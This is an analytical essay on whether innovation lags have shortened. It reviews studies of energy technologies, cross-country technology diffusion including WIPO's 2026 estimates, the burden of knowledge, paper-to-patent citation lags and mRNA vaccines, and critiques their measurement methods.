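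Within each type, the lag shows little sign of falling. In order of invention, the generation technologies took 18, 41, 37 and 22 years to reach the market, and the replacements took 13, 5, 12, 5 and 10. The new products took 23, 26, 19 and 7 years, which looks more like a decline, but the 7 is for the cash machine alone, and the 23 would be 3 if the car's lag were taken to end with Benz.

Gross and colleagues' classification is also debatable. They count the car as new, although it replaced the horse, and the mobile phone as a replacement, although it needed a new network. Their categories are reasonable, but with only 13 technologies, reclassifying one or two could change the comparison.

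### The formative phase

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, studied 16 technologies, from the steam engine to the compact fluorescent bulb. Their "formative phase" begins with the first commercial application that leads to a series of sales and ends when 2.5% of potential users have adopted the technology. For cars in the United States, it ran from 1888 to 1911. Like Agarwal and Gort's competitor-entry interval, the phase starts roughly when the innovation lag ends. Their earlier report, *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies* (2014), started the phase at invention instead.

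The formative phase lasted 22 years on average, ranging from four years for fluid catalytic cracking to 85 for the stationary steam engine. The dates are uncertain, especially for older technologies. Taking the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end for each technology raises the average to 75 years.

Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter phases in more recent technologies. Grouping their estimates by the start of commercial sales shows why:

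| Start of sales | Technologies | Mean formative phase in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1717 | Stationary steam engines | 85 |
| 1811–88 | Steamships, steam locomotives, bicycles, cars | 22 |
| 1900–08 | Motorcycles, gas power, coal power, washing machines | 17.5 |
| 1942–54 | Catalytic cracking, jet aircraft, nuclear power | 8 |
| 1970–80 | Electric bicycles, wind power, mobile phones, compact fluorescent bulbs | 21 |

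The last group of technologies took almost as long to go from invention to wide sale as those of the nineteenth century. Right truncation can't explain this, because it would have made the most recent phases look shorter. A study that stopped in the 1950s would have shown a sharp acceleration, but the three technologies in the 1942–54 group all developed around the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their intellectual property.

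Bento and Wilson also tested ten characteristics that might affect the length of the phase. Technologies that could readily replace existing ones averaged 17 years, while those that needed new infrastructure or habits averaged 31. This agrees with Gross and colleagues' comparison of replacements and new products, but the gap depends heavily on the steam engine, without which the slower group's average drops to about 20 years.

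Technologies with small units did not have shorter phases than those with large units, and neither low cost nor a short working life made a significant difference. Technologies whose units grew most in size had shorter phases, perhaps because nuclear power was one of them. Bento and Wilson had expected the opposite. Environmental technologies took 24 years and others took 15. The tests used an 80% confidence level, at which about two in ten would give a positive result by chance. Bento and Wilson found five positive results, and rightly called their results only indicative.

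### Two ways to date the same inventions

The formative phase says little about the time before the first sale, but the study's appendix contains dates for that interval too. Bento and Wilson took invention dates from published lists, patents and industry histories, and separately recorded the first significant prototype or demonstration. These are the five technologies with twentieth-century invention dates:

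| Technology | Invention | First prototype or demonstration | Start of sales | Years from invention | Years from prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet aircraft | 1928 | no date | 1952 | 24 | unknown |
| Fluid catalytic cracking | 1929 | 1940 | 1942 | 13 | 2 |
| Nuclear power | 1943 | 1951 | 1954 | 11 | 3 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | 1972 | 1973 | 1980 | 8 | 7 |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 1946 | 1979 | 6 | 33 |

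The lag shrinks at every step, from 24 years to six, when measured from invention, but grows at every step, from two years to 33, when measured from the first prototype. Neither trend deserves much confidence. The mobile phone's prototype was a car telephone, 27 years older than the patent used for its invention date. The catalytic cracker's invention date is that of an early patent on the fluidised bed, whereas the fluorescent bulb's is only a year before its prototype. The shrinking lag from invention may therefore reflect a change in what the sources counted as an invention.

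Estimates of the lag for wind power vary even more widely. Gross and colleagues put it at 22 years, from 1957 to 1979. Bento and Wilson date the invention to 1888, the first application to 1891 and the first series of sales to 1977, so the lag could be three years or 89, depending on which event counts as commercial introduction.

Bento and Wilson also cite a 1999 study by Kohli and colleagues, which found no evidence that incubation times before launch had shortened for consumer durables. This is more direct evidence against a fall in the innovation lag than Bento and Wilson's own estimates, which start only when sales begin.

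### How the end point affects the trend

The measured time to wide use depends on how "wide" is defined. In *Innovation in energy*, Gross's slides on the original review, a generation technology was in wide use once it supplied 20% of a country's electricity. The journal article set the threshold at 20% of the technology's own peak capacity. This change cut the average time between market entry and wide use from 24.3 years to 19.3 but did not affect the time before entry.

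The new rule tends to understate how long a technology takes to reach wide use if it is still spreading. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the highest number up to then, so the car reached wide use in 1954, when they had 53 million. Under the same rule applied in 1954, the threshold would have been only about 10.6 million vehicles, which Americans had passed by the mid-1920s. The car's total would then have been at most 40 years instead of 69. Mobile phones and solar panels were still spreading when Gross and colleagues collected their data, so their totals may lengthen in the same way. LED lights made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, and the 24 years the study counts for them is a minimum.

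Forecasts use still other end points. Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) reports an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection that new technologies would take from 18 to more than 100 years to go from a first prototype to 1% of the market in the leading country. Although that threshold is low, the top of the range is far longer than any time in Gross and colleagues' sample. The IEA's projection included technologies that had not yet succeeded, such as carbon capture.

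### Progress from 2020 to 2025

The IEA has since followed a list that includes technologies not yet on sale, which avoids much of the survivorship bias in the historical samples. An IEA commentary describes new energy hardware as slow to develop and commercialise, and reports that only 3% of the technologies it tracks moved up two steps towards maturity between 2020 and 2025. oEnergetice.cz's *Energy innovations face a challenge in gaining market traction* reports that about 40% of the nearly 400 technologies not yet commercial in 2020 reached a higher level of technical readiness in those five years. At that rate, if every technology had the same chance of advancing each year, moving up one level would take about ten years on average.

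Some of these technologies will never reach the market, so ten years per level overstates the wait for those that do. The figures also cover only one five-year period. They give reason to doubt that energy inventions now reach buyers within a few years, but without comparable records from earlier decades, they can't show whether progress has become faster or slower.

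## How fast technologies reached other countries

The largest data sets that show acceleration cover more than a hundred countries and go back to the eighteenth century. They measure adoption lags, the time from a technology's invention to its first use in each country. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, used such data to argue that technologies now spread faster than ever before. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* says that the telegraph and the car took about four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022.

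An adoption lag that starts at invention includes the innovation lag. Suppose somebody invents a product in 1900, a firm first sells it in 1910, and it reaches Peru in 1950. Peru's adoption lag is 50 years, and the first ten are the innovation lag. Adoption lags can therefore shrink because inventions reach the market sooner, because products then spread to other countries faster, or both.

### How to infer an arrival date from later use

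For most technologies and countries, nobody recorded the first use. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated it from later records, such as the number of telephones or the tonnage of steamships. Their method relies on the shape of the usage curve, because use grows quickly in percentage terms just after a technology arrives and more slowly later on. In simplified form, their equation for a country's use in year t is:

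log(use) = constant + log(GDP) + trend + b × [0.3 × log(t − T) − 0.7 × log(GDP per person)]

T is the year of arrival, and the adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The term log(t − T) makes the curve bend. It rises by 0.18 between the fifth and sixth years after arrival, but by only 0.02 between the 50th and 51st. If growth in telephone use is still slowing sharply in one country but has settled to a steady rate in another, the estimated arrival date is later for the first country. Comin and Hobijn estimated the trend and b from American data and applied them to every other country.

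Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, also used the height of the curve. If one country's curve looks like another's shifted 30 years to the right, its lag is 30 years longer. If its curve stays lower after the effect of late arrival has worn off, the country uses the technology less intensively.

Estimates of when a technology reached a country are approximate, as steamships show. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in a draft of their paper, put the arrival of steam and motor ships at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Counting from an American steamboat patent of 1788, the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. But Robert Fulton's steamboat was already carrying paying passengers on the Hudson in 1807, six years before the estimated American date. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter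 of the 2026 report, defines the end of the lag as the "first recorded adoption" in a country, which makes the dates sound firmer than they are.

In the draft, the method gave plausible and precise estimates for only 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology. It failed elsewhere because some records were too noisy, and others began so long after the technology arrived that the curve had almost straightened. In some African countries, growth in use sped up instead of slowing down after decolonisation or civil war. Comin and Hobijn rejected any estimate that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, but they allowed smaller errors, so a lag can be negative.

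### Lags fell while use diverged

In the published version of their study, Comin and Hobijn found a mean lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries, close to Comin and Mestieri's 42 years. In both studies, newer technologies arrived sooner. Comin and Hobijn noted in the draft that the acceleration ran throughout the two centuries of their data, so it began long before computers or postwar globalisation.

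According to Comin and Mestieri, adoption lags fell more in poor countries than in rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use widened. Non-Western countries used the average technology 47% as intensively as Western ones, and the shortfall was larger for recent inventions. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the non-Western level in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and in their model, differences in the spread of technology account for about three quarters of the increase. Late arrival accounts for most of this effect in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use accounts for most of it in the twentieth.

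*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' levels of use converged by about 4% a year within a typical technology, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925. This is compatible with the later paper's findings, though the two seem to conflict, because late adopters can catch up quickly at first and then settle at a level well below that of the leaders.

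### The 2026 estimates

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data for WIPO. They added 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. Their mean lag is 41 years. This selection from their results includes the lag of the quickest tenth of countries, meaning that a tenth had a lag of this length or less:

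| Technology | Invention date used | Countries | Mean lag in years | Quickest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 32 | 78 | 37 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 29 | 51 | 9 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 | 1 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | 19 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 | 12 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 86 | 65 | 62 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 39 | 28 | 6 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 | 39 |
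| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 | 14 | 11 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 | 11 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 21 | 37 | 36 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 32 | 23 | 13 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 1 |
| 2G | 1991 | 23 | 8 | 4 |
| 3G | 2001 | 43 | 7 | 2 |
| 4G | 2009 | 32 | 2 | −1 |

The abstract reports that lags fell from 50 years for inventions before 1950 to 15 years for those after 2000. The paper's table also shows a large fall, but it doesn't support the 15-year figure. The average lag across all the country estimates is 55 years for inventions before 1950, 16.5 for those from 1950 onwards, and about five for 3G and 4G, the only two in the table invented after 2000. The 15-year figure probably covers all the inventions since 1950.

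Part of the fall reflects a change in the mix of technologies. The six digital technologies average about ten years, while the other seven invented since 1950 average 27, about half the earlier 55. Lags also fell within a single industry. Steelmaking in general, dated from 1855, took 66 years to reach the average country. Electric arc furnaces (1907) took 48 years and oxygen furnaces (1950) took 14.

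Fink and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the lag on the year of invention, giving each technology equal weight. The lag shrinks by 1.1% for each later year of invention, or 67% over a century. It shrinks by 0.7% a year in advanced economies and 1.2% in developing ones. These trends can't continue indefinitely. The fitted lines imply that developing countries receive inventions made after about 1980 sooner than advanced economies do, which is hard to believe.

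For inventions after 1990, the decline steepens to 5.7% a year. This rate is based on 90 country estimates but only three technologies (2G, 3G and 4G), so the trend is in effect fitted to three points. Only 12 of the estimates are for advanced economies. Fink and colleagues write that countries adopt post-1990 technologies about six times faster than older ones, but six is roughly the ratio between the two rates of decline, not between the lags.

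A later post, *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), goes further, saying that each generation of technology spreads "exponentially faster" than the one before. Its table has many exceptions. The telephone took as long to spread as the telegraph, tractors took longer than cars, and solar power took twice as long as passenger aviation.

### Signal coverage as a measure of use

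Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use the average technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. For technologies invented before 1990, this relative intensity falls by 0.29% for each later year of invention, which agrees with the divergence Comin and Mestieri found. For those invented after 1990, it instead rises by 1.2% a year in one version of the regression and 0.45% in another. Developing economies use 2G at 110% of the intensity of advanced economies, 3G at 98% and 4G at 135%.

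The reversal again depends on the three mobile networks, whose data count everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage can't exceed 100% of the population, so poorer countries are bound to catch up once rich ones cover nearly everyone. Developing economies are at only 43% of the advanced-economy level for mobile phones themselves and 44% for the internet, so there is little reason to think that the gap in actual use has closed.

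### Which event starts the clock

The invention dates mark different kinds of event. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. But they date 2G from its launch in Finland in 1991, 3G from its public launch in Japan in 2001, and 4G from its commercial introduction in Norway in 2009. Dating the networks from launch leaves out their innovation lags. If engineers had demonstrated each network five years before its launch, the measured lags would be 13, 12 and seven years instead of eight, seven and two. The 2G lag would then be close to the 14 years for mobile phones, which the data set dates from 1973, six years before Bento and Wilson's date for the first sales.

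Some starting dates are debatable for other reasons. Electric cars were on sale in the 1890s, and counting from then would give a lag of more than a century. The date for wind power is 1978, when a large Danish turbine was completed, but Bento and Wilson date the invention to 1888.

Inconsistent dating can't explain the whole fall, because the data set also dates some of the old technologies from at or near their commercial introduction. It dates railways from 1825, when the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened; mail from 1840, when Britain introduced the penny post; and electricity from 1882, when Edison's Pearl Street power station began supplying customers. Their mean lags are still between 49 and 78 years, compared with eight years for 2G.

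Generative AI has no estimated lag because, according to WIPO's chapter, it is too recent to have the long-run data the method requires. However, a chart in the report's executive summary plots generative AI beside the estimated lags and cites the working paper as its source.

The claim that ChatGPT spread within days is based on time since the product's release, while the telegraph's lag is measured from 1835, before there was a commercial service. Google researchers described the transformer, the type of neural network on which ChatGPT is based, in 2017, and OpenAI described GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020. ChatGPT was released about five years after the first date and about two years after the second. Both lags are far shorter than the telegraph's 51 years, and the longer one is close to the internet's six.

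The two lags also end at different points. Someone in almost every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release, and that first use is counted as its arrival. The telegraph's arrival date is inferred from the growth of national use, so it may be years after the first message. A few early users are also weak evidence that a whole economy has adopted a technology, and use by firms is a separate measure. WIPO reports that many low-income economies are still at an early stage with generative AI because they lack internet access, data centres and skills.

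### Is 4G comparable with the railway?

A country building its first railway had to survey routes, buy land, lay track and train staff. Countries introducing 4G in 2012 had less to build, because they usually had masts, operators and millions of customers from earlier networks. ChatGPT required even less new infrastructure, since its users already had computers or phones and an internet connection.

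In their model, Comin and Hobijn distinguish a radically new technology, such as the first tractor, from a new version of it. By that distinction, 3G and 4G seem to be new versions of the mobile phone. The railway could be split into generations too. Diesel locomotives could run on existing track, so counting them as a separate technology would probably add a much shorter lag to the record.

Without the three network generations, the average lag for inventions since 1950 rises from 16.5 years to 19.5, so the long decline from 55 years hardly depends on them. Removing them also leaves no technology from after 1990, so the supposed acceleration in that period disappears.

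### Missing technologies, missing countries and record dates

For most of their sample, Fink and colleagues followed Comin and Mestieri in choosing major technologies that both rich and poor economies had widely adopted. This exposes the sample to right truncation, because an invention from 1995 that needs 50 years to spread will not qualify until 2045.

Fink and colleagues added solar power, wind power and electric cars to cover green technology, although the electric car data include only 26 countries. These three have the longest mean lags of the 13 technologies invented since 1950. Their lags average 39 years, compared with 11 for the other ten and about 39 for the six inventions of 1903–24. Energy equipment may be slow to spread, as the cases from power generation suggested. But if more of the recent inventions had been chosen for their subject instead of their success, the sample would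 probably show a smaller fall in the average lag.

Truncation may also exclude countries where a technology arrived late. The number of countries with data falls from 110 for 2G to 87 for 3G and 54 for 4G. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten annual observations for each country. If Fink and colleagues applied the same rule to 4G, whose records end in 2023, a country's data had to begin by 2013, four years after the launch. That would explain why 99% of the 4G lags are four years or less. The rule can't have worked this way for every technology, because some solar estimates imply arrival as late as 2022. Still, the two-year average for 4G covers only 32 countries, and the average for all 139 would almost certainly be longer.

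Some lags seem to reflect when record-keeping began. At least half of the 86 estimates for tractors and at least half of those for fertiliser put their arrival in about 1961. International farm statistics for most countries begin that year, which is a more likely explanation than simultaneous arrival around the world. Among the newer technologies, the average arrival dates for electric cars and the three mobile networks also fall within about a year of the start of their data. These errors affect both ends of the trend, so they make its slope uncertain without clearly biasing it in one direction.

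### Faster across borders, or faster to market?

The innovation lag is the same for every country, because it ends at the first sale anywhere in the world. If it had shrunk by ten years, adoption lags would have fallen by about ten years in every country, so a fall concentrated in the slower countries must have another cause.

The fastest tenth of countries had lags of nine years for the telegraph, one for the telephone and 12 for cars. Their lag for mobile phones and personal computers was 11 years, which is no clear improvement. But the mean lag fell from between 39 and 51 years for the three older technologies to 14 for the two newer ones, as slower countries were catching up.

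A broader comparison gives a similar result. Excluding fertiliser and electric cars, whose arrival dates are suspect, the mean lag fell from 38 years for five inventions of 1903–24 to 19 years for nine inventions of 1950–83. The lag for the quickest tenth of countries fell from 17 years to 12. A shorter innovation lag might therefore explain roughly five years of the 19-year fall, though with so few technologies those five years could easily be chance. Most of the fall came from a shorter gap between adoption in the quickest countries and adoption in the rest.

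Patent citations provide separate evidence that knowledge crossed borders faster. According to WIPO, the time before an invention was first cited in a foreign patent halved over 50 years. In 1988 foreign citations took 12% longer to appear than domestic ones, but by 2020 the difference had almost disappeared. WIPO counted only citations within five years of each patent application. This mostly prevents bias from recent patents having had less time to be cited, but it leaves out knowledge that spread more slowly.

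The same report contains examples of long waits before the first sale. According to its IEA figures for energy technologies, direct reduced iron, which is made without a blast furnace, took 62 years to go from prototype to market. Genetically modified crops took an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval. Once approved, they could spread quickly, sometimes faster in countries that adopted them later. Modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States, but only five in South Africa.

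## From scientific paper to technology, and the burden of knowledge

Some researchers think that turning science into products has become slower or harder. The most developed version of this view is Benjamin Jones's "burden of knowledge" hypothesis, that innovators must learn more, or specialise more, as knowledge accumulates. There is also evidence that new patents cite older and older scientific papers. Most of this research concerns the years before an invention exists, so it could be right even if innovation lags stayed the same or shortened.

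### A model of the burden

Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, starts from the fact that each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered. He represents knowledge as a circle, with electronics on one stretch, for example, and biochemistry on another. A person who decides to become an innovator picks a stretch and learns everything known about it. If the stretch covers a fraction b of the circle, and D is the depth of knowledge there, she has to learn an amount b × D. Her education costs:

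cost = (b × D)^ε

The exponent ε is positive, so learning more always costs more.

Ideas then come to her at random. Each requires expertise over some stretch of the circle, and if that stretch is wider than her own, she needs partners. If knowledge doubles in depth and the next generation learns 50% more than the last, each innovator can cover only three quarters as much of the circle, say 30% instead of 40%. Assuming an idea is equally likely to need any width of expertise, the share of ideas she can carry out alone falls from 40% to 30%, and the average team grows from 1.8 people to 2.2.

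In the model, longer education doesn't by itself show that the burden of knowledge is growing, because people also study longer when a growing market makes innovations more valuable. Specialisation and teamwork increase only if the burden grows fast enough. The burden could also shrink if new theories replaced or simplified old ones.

Jones tested the model with patent records and the ages of 55,000 inventors. Each decade, the age at first innovation rose by 0.6 years, the size of American teams by 17% and a measure of specialisation by 6%. The trends hold across a wide range of technologies, so a changing mix of fields probably doesn't explain them. Teams were also larger, and inventors more specialised, in fields where each patent drew on more knowledge.

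However, the model can't show that innovation lags grew longer, because it doesn't include any lags. Jones assumes that innovators carry out each idea the moment it arrives and that forming a team takes no time or money. He made these assumptions for simplicity, but finding the right partner can take time. In his example of the microprocessor, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed the architecture but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, and the project fell behind before Federico Faggin, who did know, joined them. Still, the delay was short, since Intel was selling the chip by 1971, about two years after Hoff proposed it.

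### Later first achievements

In *Age and Great Invention* (2005), Jones studied the ages at which people did the research that won Nobel Prizes or produced inventions listed in histories of technology. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Among people in the same field and from the same country, it rose by about eight years. Great innovation had apparently shifted towards fields and countries where people succeed young, which hid part of the trend.

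An older population could produce the same rise. Suppose that 30-year-olds are always twice as likely as 50-year-olds to make a great discovery. If a population has 60 researchers aged 30 and 40 aged 50, the average age at discovery is 35. With 40 aged 30 and 60 aged 50, the average is 38.6, although neither group has become more or less productive.

Jones separated the two explanations with a formula for the probability that a great innovation in year t came from somebody of age a:

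P(a in year t) = (population share at age a × innovation potential at age a) / (sum of the same product over all ages)

The population shares are known, so he could estimate how innovation potential at each age must have changed to produce the observed ages. He allowed for changes both early and late in a career. If older researchers had become more productive because of better health or more valuable experience, the change would have appeared after middle age.

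Jones estimates that great innovators began their active careers at about age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by its end. They did not make up for the later start by producing more after middle age. Part of the delay came from people finishing their doctorates later, which is consistent with the idea of a burden of knowledge.

He also compared innovators with athletes, who don't have a growing body of knowledge to master. The ages of baseball's most valuable players and of record-breakers in track and field showed no upward trend. This comparison is weaker evidence, as Jones recognises. None of the athletes was over 40, but 41% of the great innovations came after that age, so an increase in the number of older people could affect the ages of innovators without affecting those of athletes.

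Starting later reduces how much a person can invent in a lifetime, but it doesn't necessarily lengthen the time between an invention and its sale. If an engineer makes her first invention at 31 instead of 23, and a company sells it five years later, the innovation lag is still five years. The burden of knowledge could more plausibly lengthen the time between a scientific discovery and an invention that uses it, because potential inventors would need longer to understand the discovery. Researchers can measure that interval using patent citations.

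### Older papers in newer patents

A patent has to disclose earlier work relevant to the invention, including scientific papers. Cao, Lu and colleagues report in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) that across science, the average lag between a paper and a patent citing it rose from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018. They cite research by Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi, who extracted 13.1 million references to scientific papers from the text of American patents. Marx and Fuegi published this work as *Reliance on Science by Inventors* (2020), and an early version is titled *Understanding the Scientific Heritage of Innovation* (2020).

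In the early version, Marx and Fuegi give average lags of 14.4 years for papers listed on a patent's front page and 16.6 years for papers mentioned in its text. They write that the lag lengthens over time, but the figures of 8 and 15 years don't appear in their text. Cao and colleagues may have read those figures off a chart of the lag by year, so they are best treated as approximate.

Cao and colleagues found a similar rise in their own field, human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers. Across almost 70,000 patent citations to papers from four leading conferences, the average lag was 10.5 years. The median grew from about five years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014, then kept rising for one conference and fell for another. In related fields, the lag was 17 years for artificial intelligence, 13 for language processing and 10 for computer vision.

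The average lag between scientific findings and the clean energy patents that used them has risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s, according to *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*.

The lag between a paper and a patent that cites it can keep growing after a product is on sale, because a citation marks neither an invention nor a sale. A paper published in 1985 described a tablet that could sense several fingers at once. When Cao and colleagues counted its patent citations, it had 708, more than any other paper in their data. One came from a patent on touch interfaces that Apple received in 2012, a lag of 27 years, but Apple had been selling the iPhone, with its multi-touch screen, since 2007.

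### Why the lag can grow on its own

In a young field, patents can't cite old papers because there are none. The largest of the four conferences published 74 papers in 1982 and 1,200 in 2018, growing by about 8% a year. If that growth was steady and inventors chose at random from all the papers published since 1982, the average age of the papers they cited would have been about three years in 1989 and about ten in 2014. That seven-year rise is within the range that Cao and colleagues found, so the ageing of the field's literature could account for most or all of the rise they found. Clean energy research was also fairly young in the 1980s, so the same effect may have lengthened its lag.

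The explanation is less straightforward for science as a whole, which already had a large stock of old papers. Marx and Fuegi connect the longer lag to the growing number of articles. But if the number published each year grows at a constant rate, new papers arrive fast enough to keep the average age of the stock constant. At 5% growth a year, the average age is 20 years. It rises only if growth slows. If growth fell to 4% and stayed there, the average age would eventually reach 25 years. Old papers may also have become easier to find as publishers put their archives online.

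Changes in how people write patents could also affect the measured lag. Marx and Fuegi found that front-page citations rose sharply, especially in the decade before 2020, and that applicants often reuse citations from the previous year's patents. Each year of reuse adds a year to a citation's lag, even if the applicant started using the research long ago.

Part of the rise in the average lag in Cao and colleagues' data may be a composition effect, because self-citations, which have shorter lags, fell from around 20% of the total to 5%. Inventors cite their own papers after an average of less than 6.3 years, compared with more than 14.6 years for everyone else in 2018. If both lags stayed at those levels, the fall in self-citations would lengthen the overall average by about 1.2 years. The short lag for self-citations also suggests that researchers who develop their own discoveries can still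 move fairly quickly.

All these measurements start with a patent and look back at the papers it cites. Measuring forward from a paper to its first patent citation avoids the problem of a growing stock, but it brings back right truncation, because recent papers can show only short lags. Cao and colleagues found an average lag of 7.5 years among all the papers that patents had cited, but 10.4 years among those published before 2000.

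The same problem can easily make the lag seem to have shortened when it hasn't. Ke's *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) used 3.7 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 1999. Those that patents had cited by 2012 were first cited after an average of 9.6 years. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports a much shorter lag for research that the European Research Council funded between 2007 and 2016.

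If the true mean were still 9.6 years and waiting times followed an exponential distribution, papers that were eight years old when the council counted would show a mean of about 3.5 years, because longer waits would not yet have ended. The lower mean therefore doesn't establish that science now reaches technology almost three times as fast. The European projects also covered every field of science, not just biomedicine.

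Even studies of similar patents can give very different averages. Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine, puts the time between a patent application and the papers it directly cites at about six years, less than half of Marx and Fuegi's figure. Measuring to the application date instead of the grant date would shorten the lag, but probably not by eight years. A trend is therefore credible only if it is measured within a single data set.

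A better test would compare how many papers from, say, 1985 and 2005 received a patent citation within ten years, and how soon. It should also keep fields separate, because lags differ widely even within biomedicine. Ke found that patents cited basic research sooner than clinical research, and papers that combined ideas in unusual ways sooner than conventional ones. So a shift towards basic biomedical research could shorten the average lag by itself.

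### Have science-based products become rarer?

Jeffrey Funk's *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2017) argues that few recent technologies came directly from advances in science. Funk examined 143 private start-ups that investors valued at a billion dollars or more, most founded between 2002 and 2012. Only eight cited more than ten scientific or engineering papers in their patents, and six of those worked in biotechnology or bioelectronics. Another 119 offered internet services, which in Funk's view owed more to steady improvements in chips, screens and connection speeds than to new science.

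He also checked 40 technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had predicted would be breakthroughs between 2001 and 2005. He found sales figures for 33, of which 22 were below $1 billion and only four had passed $10 billion. Eight technologies the magazine had not picked, including smartphones and cloud computing, had also passed $10 billion by 2015.

One objection is that start-ups may license patents from others and so depend on more papers than their own patents cite. Funk replies that doubling the number of papers would hardly change the result. A more serious problem is that he looked at only one generation of start-ups. Without a similar count for companies founded in the 1970s or 1980s, the data can't show that science-based successes have become rarer.

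The sample also favours businesses that grow quickly. A company founded in 2007 had only ten years to reach a billion-dollar valuation by 2017, which may be enough for an online shop but not for a company developing a new material. The count leaves out science-based companies that had already gone public, and new products from established firms.

The comparison of predictions with successes is biased too. Funk chose his eight technologies partly because they had done well, whereas the magazine chose before anyone knew how its technologies would do. The predictions also had little more than a decade to succeed. One of them was RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that biologists described in 1998. American regulators approved the first drug based on it in 2018, a year after Funk's article.

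Patent data are more favourable to science. Clancy's *How useful is science* reports that the average number of scientific citations per patent rose from almost zero in 1980 to about four. It also describes how Watzinger and Schnitzer used stock prices to estimate what patents were worth to their owners. Patents that cited science directly were worth nearly $3 million more, in 1982 dollars, than similar patents with no connection to science. Some of the extra citations may be due to patent lawyers becoming more cautious, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a decline in the use of science.

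Funk doubts that products now take less time to commercialise, and points out that science-based technologies can take many decades. His examples are solar cells, based on an effect discovered in the 1840s, and LEDs, based on one discovered in the early 1900s. These intervals run from the discovery of a physical effect to widespread use. But the innovation lag for solar cells, from Bell Laboratories' first silicon cell to the earliest commercial use, was only about a year.

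His other evidence is that basic research produces too little for its cost. US government spending on it, adjusted for inflation, rose about twentyfold between 1953 and 2012, while few science-based technologies succeeded. But a low success rate doesn't imply a long lag. If one discovery in 50 leads to a product instead of one in ten, the successful ones may still take the same time to become products.

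### More effort per advance

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and co-authors argued more broadly that research has become less productive. They estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. One explanation for such a decline, from Jones's model, is that narrowly trained innovators produce less on their own and have to work in larger teams.

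The chip industry also shows why more research effort need not mean a longer wait. Companies kept the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years for most of that period by increasing the number of researchers 18-fold.

The innovation lag could also stay the same while research productivity falls. Suppose that ten researchers once took four years to invent a product, which a firm sold three years later. If a comparable invention now takes 100 researchers four years and still goes on sale three years later, research productivity has fallen by 90% but the lag hasn't changed. The lag would grow only if the additional work came after the first working demonstration, for example in longer safety trials, and more staff couldn't speed it up. Bloom and co-authors did not measure the innovation lag.

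The dispute over "disruptiveness" provides even less evidence about lags. A paper or patent counts as disruptive if later work cites it without also citing the work it built on. Critics of the 2023 *Nature* paper that reported a decline have objected to missing citations as well as the truncation that Macher and colleagues identified. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), a reply by the same researchers to another group of critics, reports that the decline remains with those critics' preferred data and exclusions.

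Whoever is right, the index measures which works people cite together, not how long a product takes to reach the market. Less disruptive inventions might have shorter lags, since companies can often make an improved version of an existing product in the same factories and sell it to the same customers. A real decline in disruptiveness could therefore lower the average lag while making innovation less valuable.

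### mRNA vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known recent example of science reaching the public quickly. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. Researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech mRNA vaccine on 2 December that year and began vaccinating the public six days later.

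The vaccine depended on much older research, and the lag varies with the starting point:

| Starting point | Year | Years to the first authorised vaccine, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists identify messenger RNA | 1961 | 59 |
| Injected mRNA makes mouse muscle produce proteins | 1990 | 30 |
| An mRNA flu vaccine produces an immune response in mice | 1993 | 27 |
| Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman show how to modify mRNA so that it causes less inflammation | 2005 | 15 |
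| First human trial of an mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease (rabies) begins | 2013 | 7 |
| Researchers publish the coronavirus genome | 2020 | under 1 |

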